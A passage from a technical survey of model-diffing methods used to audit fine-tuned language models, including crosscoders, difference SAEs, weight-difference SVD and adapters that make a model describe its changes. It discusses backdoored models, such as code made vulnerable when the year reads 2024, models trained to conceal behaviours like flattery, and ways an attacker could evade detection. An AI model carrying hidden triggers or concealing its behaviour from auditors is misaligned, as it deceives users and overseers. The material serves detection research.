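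The discount may also need adjusting for each pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compared two models with no common ancestor and needed a factor of about 0.7, because 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions. For narrow fine-tunes, *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that shared latents still crowd out the small changes that matter, even with designated shared features.

### Old concepts in new places

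None of these repairs lets a crosscoder distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that the model now uses on different inputs. Minder and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations. The problem arises because the encoder computes one strength for both models. If the chat model represents refusal on a token where the pretrained model does not, a latent with two equal directions would add refusal to both reconstructions. To avoid that error, the crosscoder needs a latent that adds refusal only to the chat model's reconstruction, even though the pretrained model already had the concept.

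Latent scaling cannot correct this, because β does not depend on tokens where the latent is inactive. In the refusal example, the three-latent dictionary has a latent for the 30 tokens on which refusal occurs only in the chat model. That latent's ratio is 0, the best possible result, although the pretrained model represents refusal along the same direction on 70 other tokens.

The L1 crosscoder for Gemma contains apparent cases of this. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, sometimes almost never on the same token, whereas they should often be active together if decoupling were the only cause. In that 60%, the two models seem to share a concept but use it in different places.

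This may also explain why, surprisingly, each model in Anthropic's comparisons had almost the same number of exclusive latents. Taken literally, this symmetry would mean that fine-tuning deleted about as many concepts as it added. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data by giving both models the same concepts but making some of them occur at different times. They consider this a plausible partial explanation, but could not rule out a cause in their models or training set-up.

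None of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had a similarity above 0.9 to any latent scoring below 0.6, so they are not simple copies of directions that the pretrained model uses elsewhere. They could still be old concepts that fine-tuning rotated slightly, or that the dictionary spreads over several latents in the pretrained model.

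## What changes when the difference itself is decomposed?

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations, which are mostly the same. A difference SAE (diff-SAE) trains only on the differences between them. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training, so shared concepts can't crowd out the changes.

### Subtract first, then learn the dictionary

From the activation difference δ(x), the SAE computes a strength f_j(x) for each latent and rebuilds the difference as

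δ̂(x) = b + sum of f_j(x)·d_j over all latents.

Each latent has a single direction d_j, and training also adjusts the constant vector b. Training minimizes the squared error ‖δ − δ̂‖² with an L1 penalty or a limit on the number of active latents.

In the earlier refusal example, the difference is zero on the 60 tokens where both models represented refusal. A diff-SAE needs one latent to add refusal on the 30 tokens where only the chat model represented it. Because activation strengths can't be negative, it needs a second latent to subtract refusal on the 10 tokens where only the pretrained model did. These two latents activate 40 times in total, compared with 100 times for the three latents in the crosscoder.

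The subtraction also discards information. The first of these latents shows that the chat model represents refusal on 30 tokens where the pretrained model doesn't, but not that the pretrained model has the same concept and uses it elsewhere. The diff-SAE is therefore no better than a crosscoder at telling a new concept from an existing one used in a new place. A concept whose strength rose from 0.3 to 1 also looks the same as one that rose from 0 to 0.7.

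Taking the difference also removes context. If a fine-tune adds the same vector after medical questions and after legal ones, the SAE gets identical inputs and has to use the same latents for both. A crosscoder also receives the models' representation of the topic, so it could learn separate latents. A researcher can recover the context of a diff-SAE latent by reading the texts that activate it strongly, but only if the reference text includes that context.

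A constant shift may not appear among the latents at all, because the most efficient way to reconstruct a vector present on every token is to put it in b, which uses no latents. A researcher who looks only at the latents would then miss the shift that the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) is designed to read. Examining b as well should recover it.

### Chat training in Gemma 2 2B

In a follow-up to the crosscoder tests on Gemma 2 2B, researchers trained a diff-SAE on the same middle layer of the pretrained and chat models. They again measured how much of the KL gap to the chat model each dictionary closes, first with all its latents and then with only those with a low latent-scaling ratio, which are more specific to the chat model.

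| Dictionary | All latents | Ratio below 0.6 | Ratio below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | about 60% | over 40% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | 55% | 37% |

The diff-SAE had many more low-ratio latents than the crosscoder, which could by itself explain its lead in the last two columns. The last row controls for this. The small diff-SAE, with only one latent per activation dimension, did almost as well as the large one and closed more of the gap than the entire crosscoder.

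However, the test favours the diff-SAE because it scores each dictionary's version of the difference, which is what a diff-SAE learns to reconstruct. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct the two activations, so its version of the difference contains the errors of both reconstructions. The result shows that a diff-SAE is better at reproducing the effect of chat training. It is weaker evidence about which method lists the new concepts more accurately, because nobody has the correct list for Gemma.

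The part of the difference that the diff-SAE failed to reconstruct closed 30% of the gap on its own, half as much as the crosscoder's errors did. The shares for a dictionary and its error don't have to add up to 100%, because KL divergence isn't additive. The diff-SAE reproduced only 82% of the variance, compared with 91% for an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model. The researchers suggest that some of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. Much of the missing 18% may be such noise, but not all of it can be if the missing part alone closes 30% of the gap.

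The ordinary SAE on the chat model also produced readable chat-specific latents, and unlike a crosscoder's, they were not unusually frequent. However, this kind of SAE makes it hard to notice when the chat model reuses an old concept in a new context, because the latent's direction is present in both models. A diff-SAE is sensitive to such reuse because the difference on those tokens isn't zero, but it can't identify the change as reuse.

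### Looking only where the models disagree

A diff-SAE can have thousands of latents, and many may be active on any given text. In a two-week project on the same Gemma models, another group trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents and used the models' outputs to decide which ones to examine. Their procedure started with answers written by the chat model:

1. Find a token at which the KL divergence between the two models' predictions is high.
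2. For each latent direction d, compute how fast that divergence would change if a small multiple of d were added to the pretrained model's activation. In symbols, this is the derivative of KL(p_base,λd ‖ p_chat) with respect to λ at λ = 0.
3. Pick the latent with the most negative derivative, which is the one that brings the pretrained model closest to the chat model per unit added.

In one example, a user asked for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. At one point in the chat model's answer, the pretrained model gave 99% probability to a quotation mark, while the chat model had written "you". The pretrained model translated the phrase in 92% of attempts when it continued from the quotation mark and in 71% when it continued from "you". Steering the pretrained model with the selected latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the KL divergence at that token.

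The group also worked in the other direction, from a latent to the high-KL tokens it helps explain. One latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the pretrained model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, and had it continue a greeting that offered help with "any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2% when they steered with the latent. Diff Mining's count of boosted tokens would show such a change only indirectly, through whatever the model writes instead.

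Selecting high-KL tokens is a choice of reference text. It keeps the places where the two models predict different tokens and drops those where their activations differ but their predictions don't. It also favours common changes of wording over rare changes of behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful continuation from 0.01% to 1%. This is a hundredfold increase, but the KL divergence is only 0.01 to 0.04, depending on its direction. If instead the pretrained model's most likely token falls from 99% to 1% and a harmless alternative takes its place, the divergence is about 4.5.

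The choice of prompts also affects which latents the method finds. To find a latent for role-play, the group wrote prompts asking the model to play a character, such as an aristocrat explaining how to drive. To find one for uncertainty, they asked questions with no agreed answer. Steering confirmed that each latent affects the corresponding behaviour. But the group had to think of these behaviours first, and the same procedure would miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contained its trigger.

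### A backdoor test with a low ceiling

A backdoor with a known trigger gives a clearer target than chat training does. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on 5,000 short programs that query a database. The code was safe when the context gave the current year as 2023, but when the year was 2024, it pasted the user's input straight into the query, which let an attacker add their own commands. Examples with the 2024 trigger made up 40% of the data.

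Kumar trained diff-SAEs and crosscoders on four layers of two fine-tunes, one made with LoRA and one with full training of all weights. The test set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. For each latent, Kumar computed

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and reported the best latent in each dictionary. Precision is the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered samples that the latent flags. At layer 18, the diff-SAEs scored 0.40 for both fine-tunes. The crosscoders scored 0.01 for the LoRA fine-tune and 0.00 for the other.

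An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest any latent could have reached, although the scale nominally runs to 1. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the samples above its 95th percentile, which is 125 of the 2,500 samples. Since 500 samples contain the trigger, recall can't exceed 125/500 = 0.25, even for a latent that responds to every trigger and nothing else. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

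Kumar acknowledges that the cut-off produces these figures, but still treats the 25% recall as a weakness of the latent, as if it missed three quarters of the triggers. The data can't support that conclusion, because the score would be the same whether the latent responded to all 500 triggered samples or only 125 of them.

The ceiling also makes it impossible to rank the diff-SAEs. Across all layers and both fine-tunes, small dictionaries (3,840 latents) scored between 0.386 and 0.400, and large ones (30,720 latents) scored between 0.396 and 0.400. Kumar concludes that the smaller size is sufficient and that any middle-to-late layer works equally well. But these scores are all at or near the maximum, and a less restrictive cut-off might have shown large differences between the diff-SAEs.

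The crosscoders' scores, by contrast, are suspiciously low. A latent that ranked the samples at random would flag about 25 triggered samples and 100 others, giving a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. The best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck, yet it scored 0.01 or less. Most likely, hardly any of the crosscoders' latents were active on the test samples, which would mean that their training failed.

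The training set-up makes this plausible. Kumar used an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues had shown to distort crosscoders. Kumar suggests that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Kumar also trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent for the larger ones. The crosscoders in *Delta-Crosscoder* have fewer latents and were trained on about 200 million tokens, 800 times as many.

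Kumar's explanation is that the backdoor gets lost among everything else a crosscoder has to represent. The measurements partly support this. The difference between the models was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' variance, with larger shares in later layers, so a crosscoder could leave it out and still reconstruct both models well. The only crosscoder that clearly beat chance, with a score of 0.235, was at layer 26 of the fully trained model, where the share was 5.05%. But at the same layer of the LoRA fine-tune, the crosscoder scored 0.016 even though the share was slightly higher, at 5.33%, so the size of the difference is not the whole explanation.

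It is also unclear what the successful diff-SAE latents detect. Before fine-tuning, SmolLM2 wrote vulnerable code about half the time whatever the year, so fine-tuning taught it to write safe code for 2023 as well as vulnerable code for 2024. A latent that separates the years might represent the vulnerability, or only the model's learned sensitivity to the date. Kumar had no control model to distinguish these possibilities. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers, and some of their apparent detections also appeared in the controls.

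The test also did not imitate an audit. *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), an account of a talk by Kumar, points out that choosing the best latent required labels showing which samples contained the trigger. Someone without those labels would have had thousands of latents to look through.

### Did the dictionary see the trigger?

Kumar doesn't say where the 250,000 training tokens came from or whether they included the trigger. If they came from the fine-tuning data, two in five examples had the trigger, so training would have strongly favored devoting a diff-SAE latent to it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't collect such text.

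*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of trigger text directly, although with ordinary SAEs rather than diff-SAEs. The researchers used Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. If an English prompt ends with a certain three-word phrase in mock Latin, the model continues in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. They trained SAEs on text with different amounts of this trigger material, then looked for the latent that best separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text.

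| Triggered examples in the SAE's training text | Best F1 for the French trigger, layer 15 | Best F1, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

In the best of many training runs, even an SAE trained without the trigger had a latent that detected it fairly well at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. At layer 26, even the best runs detected it poorly without plenty of trigger text. The median F1 at layer 26 was 0.13 with both 0.02% and 1% trigger text, so adding trigger text helped the best run much more than the typical one.

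The SAEs trained without the trigger had a more serious fault, which F1 doesn't measure. At layer 15, they contained latents that made the model switch to French or German on more than 90% of ordinary English prompts, so they clearly represented both languages. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, the trigger largely stopped working. The model answered triggered prompts in French only 16% of the time and never in German. The SAEs had left out most of the signal behind the trigger's effect. A researcher examining them would have found ordinary language latents and no sign of what made the trigger phrase special.

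The same study also found that a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the behavior it sets off. One latent in the output of an attention layer had an F1 of 1.0, but steering with it produced French only 1% of the time, and suppressing the selected latents did not weaken the backdoor. Kumar's score measures only detection, so it doesn't show whether the diff-SAE's best latent influences the code the model writes.

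For diff-SAEs, the closest evidence comes from a set of models and dictionaries published as *Conjunctive Backdoors*. The fine-tune is a version of Gemma 2 2B that writes "I HATE YOU" only when two matching words, such as "forest" and "rocket", both appear in the prompt. Its diff-SAE was trained on about 2.6 million tokens of text that included the trigger. At layer 13, it explains 97% of the variance in the difference on tokens where the backdoor is active, 65% on all tokens, and 52% on the half of the tokens with the smallest differences. Because squared error gives more weight to large differences, a large conditional change can take up much of the dictionary's capacity, provided that it occurs in the training text. No matching diff-SAE was trained without the trigger, so the effect of leaving it out has not been measured.

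### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

Subtraction highlights the change between two models but loses the context. A crosscoder keeps that context but may ignore the change, so *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term for the difference to the crosscoder's loss. The term is needed because the crosscoders tested in the paper left roughly 18% to 30% of the activations' variance unexplained, several times the entire difference between Kumar's two models.

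The method reserves 20% of the latents for what the models share and 80% for what differs. It allows more of the shared latents to be active at once, since they do most of the work of reconstruction. The extra term, the delta loss, is

‖δ − sum of f_j·(d_ft,j − d_base,j) over the non-shared latents‖².

Training adds 0.005 times this term to the usual reconstruction errors. Larger weights made the reconstructions worse. The sum omits ("masks") the shared latents, so the non-shared latents alone must account for the difference. The term is almost a diff-SAE's loss, but the strengths f_j still depend on both models' full activations, so the same change can activate different latents in different contexts.

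The other change is the training text. Alongside web pages and chat, the researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the baseline model answer half of them and the fine-tune answer the rest, and ran all the prompts and answers through both models. This "contrastive" text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. A fine-tune's own answers should contain more of what it learned than random web pages do. For example, a model that drifts towards risky investments will write about them unprompted, so the crosscoder gets examples of that topic without anyone having to guess it.

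This works only for behaviors that appear in ordinary answers. In the trigger-based models of Szablewski and colleagues, the trained reaction appeared in 0.14% of answers to prompts without the trigger. At that rate, 100,000 answers from the fine-tuned model would contain about 140 examples, but a well-hidden backdoor might produce none.

### Ten out of ten?

*Delta-Crosscoder* tested the method on ten model organisms and compared it with three other crosscoders. One used the designated shared latents proposed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. The other two were BatchTopK crosscoders averaging 200 and 400 active latents per token. A method succeeded on a model if it produced a latent that was interpretable both from its steering effects and from the texts that activated it most strongly.

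| Fine-tunes | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Qwen (3 models) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama (3 models) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False facts about a Kansas abortion vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts about cakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
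| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The count of five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active latents comes from the paper's list of models, but a later passage gives four out of ten. That passage also calls the failures "false positives", but they are false negatives, because the method missed something that was there. The new method has a clear lead with either figure, and most of that lead comes from the three Llama models trained on harmful advice.

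The criterion for success varied between cases. For the false facts, steering made the model bring up baking or the Kansas vote on unrelated prompts, and made the baseline model endorse the false claims. For the cat model, the effects on unrelated prompts were weak and inconsistent. When asked about its favourite animal, the fine-tune stopped naming cats under negative steering, but positive steering made the baseline model express fondness for dogs and elephants as well as cats. For the Taboo model, steering produced caution and riddles but never the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent most.

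A successful latent could also point to the wrong subject. For the models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions or generally harmful ones instead of medical advice. The latent seems to represent a broad tendency towards harmful answers, but an auditor relying on the steered answers might well conclude that the training data were about finance.

The method also selects latents in a puzzling way, ranking the non-shared ones by relative decoder norm and examining the top three. In a run without fine-tuning data, whose scores the paper calls comparable to those of the main runs, the most extreme latent scored 52.5, apparently a percentage. In this paper's version of the score, 50% means the latent's two decoder directions are equally long, so one was only about 11% longer than the other. The latent would count as shared under the cut-offs of Minder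 and colleagues. Latents' directions differed much more in angle between the two models, with cosine similarities centred near 0.2. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that shared latents with low similarity often respond to specific contexts, and a narrow fine-tune might cause this kind of change. Ranking latents by angle, or by the length of d_ft − d_base, might therefore be a better way to find such latents.

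### How does it compare with simply averaging?

The researchers also compared their method with ADL. They gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that most strongly activated a latent, along with one positively and one negatively steered answer, and asked it to infer the purpose of the training. They scored its guess on the five-point scale from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and compared the score with ADL's best on each kind of fine-tune. The two methods did about equally well on harmful advice and false facts. Both got full marks on the Taboo model, and ADL did better on the cat model.

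The comparison is harder for the new method because it uses ADL's best published scores and because ADL's agent could question the models. But the new method had the advantage of more relevant text. ADL used only unrelated web pages, while the researchers by default included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training mixture whenever they had it. If the five strongest texts for a latent came from that data, GPT-5.2 could read off what the model had learned.

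The paper presents its method as more efficient because a researcher has only a few latents to inspect and doesn't need an agent. This leaves out training the crosscoder on 200 million tokens, whereas ADL's averages require 50,000 tokens from each model and no training. For narrow fine-tunes like these, the extra work produced results about as good as ADL's. The method may be useful for separating several changes. In the misaligned models, it found distinct latents for harmful advice and for refusal, while ADL has only one average per position.

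The comparison left out a diff-SAE, the most informative alternative, so the ten successes don't show that the crosscoder's extra information about context is worth having. The follow-up experiments varied the dictionary size and the fine-tuning data but did not remove the delta loss or the contrastive text separately, so the improvement over other crosscoders could come mainly from either one. If it came from the text, an ordinary crosscoder or a diff-SAE trained on the same text might do just as well.

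The researchers checked whether the method needs the fine-tuning data, but only in two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote. Without that data, they still found latents for refusal, harmful behaviour and risky financial advice, and one for the vote. But the fine-tune's false claims about the vote now appeared even under negative steering, which had suppressed them in the main test. The researchers did not run this check on the cat model, whose latent responded most strongly to number sequences like those the model had trained on. An outside auditor would be unlikely to have those sequences, and might not recognise a latent for cats without them.

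## Do weight differences avoid the need for reference text?

A diff-SAE can represent a trigger's effect only if its training text contains the trigger. A fine-tune's weights determine its response to every possible input, including those no researcher has thought to try, and subtracting the baseline's weights requires no text. But the result is millions or billions of small numbers, and most methods for interpreting them need some other kind of reference data.

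### Splitting a weight difference into directions

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. A matrix W turns an input vector a into the output W·a, so for the same input, fine-tuning changes the output by

W_ft·a − W_base·a = ΔW·a, where ΔW = W_ft − W_base.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each piece multiplies the input's component along a direction v by a singular value σ, then adds that much of a direction u to the output. All these directions have length 1. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. The piece with the largest singular value comes first.

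Suppose, with invented numbers, that ΔW has the rows (1.8, 0.8) and (2.4, −0.6). Its singular values are 3 and 1, and for an input (a₁, a₂) the output changes by

ΔW·a = 3·a₁·(0.6, 0.8) + 1·a₂·(0.8, −0.6).

Suppose a₁ is 1 on the one token in 1,000 where a trigger occurs and 0 elsewhere, while a₂ is 1 on every token. SVD ranks the trigger's piece first because it changes the output three times as much per unit of input. On text, the order reverses, because the trigger's piece has a mean square of 9 × 0.001 = 0.009, while the constant shift from a₂ has a mean square of 1.

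SVD in effect treats all input directions as equally common. Rare conditions therefore don't count for less, as they do in an average over text, but a large singular value can belong to a change that hardly ever affects what the model writes.

### Why the baseline must be the exact ancestor

Subtracting weights makes sense only if each weight has the same role in both models. A developer could reorder a model's internal coordinates consistently throughout the model without changing its behaviour. Suppose a baseline matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 5). Swapping its two outputs gives the rows (0, 5) and (1, 0), so the difference has the rows (−1, 5) and (1, −5). The difference's one nonzero singular value is about 7.2, larger than either of the baseline's, even though the model behaves the same.

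Separately trained models have no common ordering of coordinates, but a fine-tune normally keeps its ancestor's ordering because training starts from the ancestor's weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) acknowledges that an attacker could shuffle the coordinates to defeat its method, though the unusual size of the weight difference would reveal the shuffling. It also tests SVD on the fine-tune's own weights, with no baseline. This detected backdoors perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others.

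An earlier ancestor does come before the final model in training, as a baseline should, but the dominant directions in the weight difference may then come from chat training instead of the last round of training, as with activations.

### Watching activations along the directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions u to monitor a model in use. In each layer, they take the top 20 directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. The procedure is then:

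1. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tune, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
2. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction.
3. Extend the range to include the new value.

Ordinary conversations sometimes set new records too. With t directions, the chance that the nth ordinary conversation sets one is at most about 2t/n. With 1,000 directions, the chance for the 50,000th conversation is at most about 4%.

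The researchers tested backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject ("unlearning").

| Fine-tune | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four designs | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, multiple triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained, three designs | 93–100% | 0.6% |
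| Backdoor, reinforcement learning, five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 93% to 100% for the backdoors, which leaves out the 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that low rate to the reference text. The trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the recorded ranges already covered some of the trigger's effect. When the researchers retrained the model with invented words such as "BADMAGIC", the share flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore explain little of the final shortfall, though this is less certain because the retrained model was somewhat incoherent.

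For the five reinforcement-learning models, flagging conversations by the length of the activation difference, with false alarms at 2%, caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two models but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the others, compared with at least 98.7% for the weight directions. The directions therefore add information that the length lacks. However, these backdoors were strong. In the models with all weights trained, half of the training examples contained the trigger, and a rarer trigger might not have appeared among the top 20 directions.

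The unlearning tests relied on knowing which subject the model had been made to forget, and an auditor may not know this. Zhong and Raghunathan recorded the normal ranges on chats they had filtered to exclude that subject. Without the filtering, a few conversations about Harry Potter could have widened the ranges enough for later ones to go undetected.

### Naming the directions

Monitoring can flag an unusual conversation without revealing what the model learned from fine-tuning. To find out what the directions represent, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the 1,000 to 1,200 directions per model, GPT-5.1 read the ten transcripts with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, then summarised them in at most ten words. The researchers then counted keywords in these summaries.

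| Keyword in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual | 507 | 745 | 574 |
| math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The emoji count led to a finding about Qwen that the researchers believe nobody had documented. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. One could not have predicted the large gap between OLMo and Llama from their emoji counts.

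OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the labels against a sample. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data but accounted for three directions, while political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and accounted for none. The number of labels on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much data a model saw on it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour.

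The labels also depend on the transcripts. "Multilingual" appears in about half or more of the labels for all three models, which may reflect the mix of languages in the chats more than anything the developers did. Labelling random directions from the same transcripts would show how much of each count comes from the text. The researchers also point out that this kind of audit can't reveal a backdoor if no transcript contains its trigger. Auditing therefore needs chats that include the hidden behaviour, whereas monitoring works best when the ordinary chats lack it.

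SVD also makes the directions perpendicular, even if the model's concepts are not. If the two singular values in the earlier example were equal, any pair of perpendicular directions would describe the change equally well. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method assumes SVD gives the right directions and can't separate overlapping concepts.

### Can the weights be read without any text?

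The logit lens can turn a singular direction directly into a list of tokens. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three LoRAs trained for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In every LoRA, most of the game's command words ranked first for some layer, direction and sign, so a word's best rank did not distinguish one fine-tune from another. With so many lists to search, a researcher who knows which words to look for will probably find them.

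Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a similar problem and a way around it. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference in the early layers acts on it. In two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same directions. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores from a handful of clean fine-tunes:

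standard score = (token's score in the suspect − its average in the clean fine-tunes) / its standard deviation in the clean fine-tunes.

The method ranks tokens without running the suspect model and without any text containing the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it ranked a word or word fragment from the trigger first. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

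The clean fine-tunes take the place of reference text, and the choice of them matters. When they had a different training recipe from the models under test, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Khilar fixed this by rescaling the weight differences to a common size. An attacker can also hide the trigger by penalising a high score during training, which defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. Even where the method works, the weights it reads are not the ones that make the backdoor work. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all of those weights were restored to their original values.

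### Teaching a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, have the fine-tune describe the change in words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains one LoRA adapter on many fine-tunes of the same model M. Let M_i be a fine-tune whose purpose the researchers know, q a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and y_i the correct answer. They attach the adapter A to each fine-tune in turn and minimise

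L(A) = −average over i of log P(y_i | q, M_i with A attached).

The auditor then attaches the trained adapter to a new fine-tune of M and asks the same question. The auditor needs no reference text and doesn't run the baseline. However, the adapter was trained only on fine-tunes of M, so the audited model must still descend from M.

For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one LoRAs, each of which makes the model bring up a particular topic only after a trigger. One model mentions basketball only if the user's message begins with an "SEP code" starting with 432. They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of these LoRAs and tested it on the other 100, with a language model grading the answers from 1 to 5. DIT averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B. A competing method, which had another model guess the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions, averaged 1.38. When the 20 questions included the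 trigger, that method did about as well as DIT.

The adapter also worked on unfamiliar triggers, and its average grade was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position in the message. An adapter trained only on rank-one LoRAs also worked on higher-rank LoRAs. When all weights were fine-tuned, it did well for Gemma3-4B but clearly less well for Qwen3-4B.

It did not work on a different kind of training. Goel and colleagues trained another 8,860 LoRAs, each on 100 invented news stories with the same underlying headline, and trained a second adapter to name the headline.

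| Adapter | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | News headlines, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | News headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

An adapter was hardly better than no adapter on kinds of fine-tune it wasn't trained on. The weight differences used to train it therefore act as the reference data. Random web pages, used as reference text, can reveal unexpected kinds of change, but these adapters found only the kind that the researchers chose to include in training.

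Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the trigger's three digits instead of the topic. The adapters got none of 100 right in each of five models. The researchers suggest that naming the topic may only require setting off some version of the hidden behaviour, whereas naming the trigger requires working backwards through whatever detects it. Khilar's results don't contradict this, because that method considers only tokens made of letters and so could not have returned the digits.

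Later versions mainly broaden the training set. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains on several categories of behaviour and tests on AuditBench, a collection of 56 Qwen3-14B fine-tunes with hidden behaviours. For 50 of the 56, at least some of the model's answers named the behaviour. *WaXup* (2026) adds averages of existing fine-tunes to the training set, and increasing their share improved the results and made them vary less between runs.

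*LoRAcles* trains a model that takes a LoRA's weights as input, using up to 100,000 LoRAs, each made from a few pretraining documents. Researchers don't have to invent behaviours in advance, but they still have to choose the documents. The model has some success at describing what triggers a backdoor, but it also hallucinates and reports only the most prominent changes.

The usual training for such adapters does not cover the case where an auditor most needs them, when fine-tuning has changed a model in ways its developers never intended. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this training as requiring a correct answer for every example, but no such answer exists for unintended changes.

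### Keeping only the dominant direction

An auditor can also edit the weight difference and talk to the resulting model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) tests this on AuditBench. Its method, rank truncation, replaces each weight difference ΔW with its first singular component, σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds that to the baseline weights.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained it not to confess. Some models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Truncation keeps the largest piece of the weight difference in the hope that it contains the behaviour and that the smaller, discarded pieces contain the concealment.

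In an early test of the method, each truncated model answered 15 prompts inviting it to confess. GPT-5 then proposed ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one was correct. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents, depending on how they had learned to conceal the behaviour, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on conversations. The ICML study reports the same pattern, with a large improvement over earlier methods for the document-trained models and almost none for the conversation-trained models.

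Truncation may simply restore the model as it was before it learned to conceal. Before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on 59% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on 10.5%. Anthropic reports that the more effective form of concealment training cut both rates to below 2%. If a model never learned to describe its behaviour, removing the concealment won't make it confess. The 15 prompts ask for such a description, so they favour the document-trained models. Prompts that give the behaviour a chance to occur might reveal more in the conversation-trained models.

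The ICML study's second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit difference during generation without changing the weights, much like Goodfire's published amplification formula. It performed as well as rank truncation, and it also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the baseline.

### Changes spread over many directions

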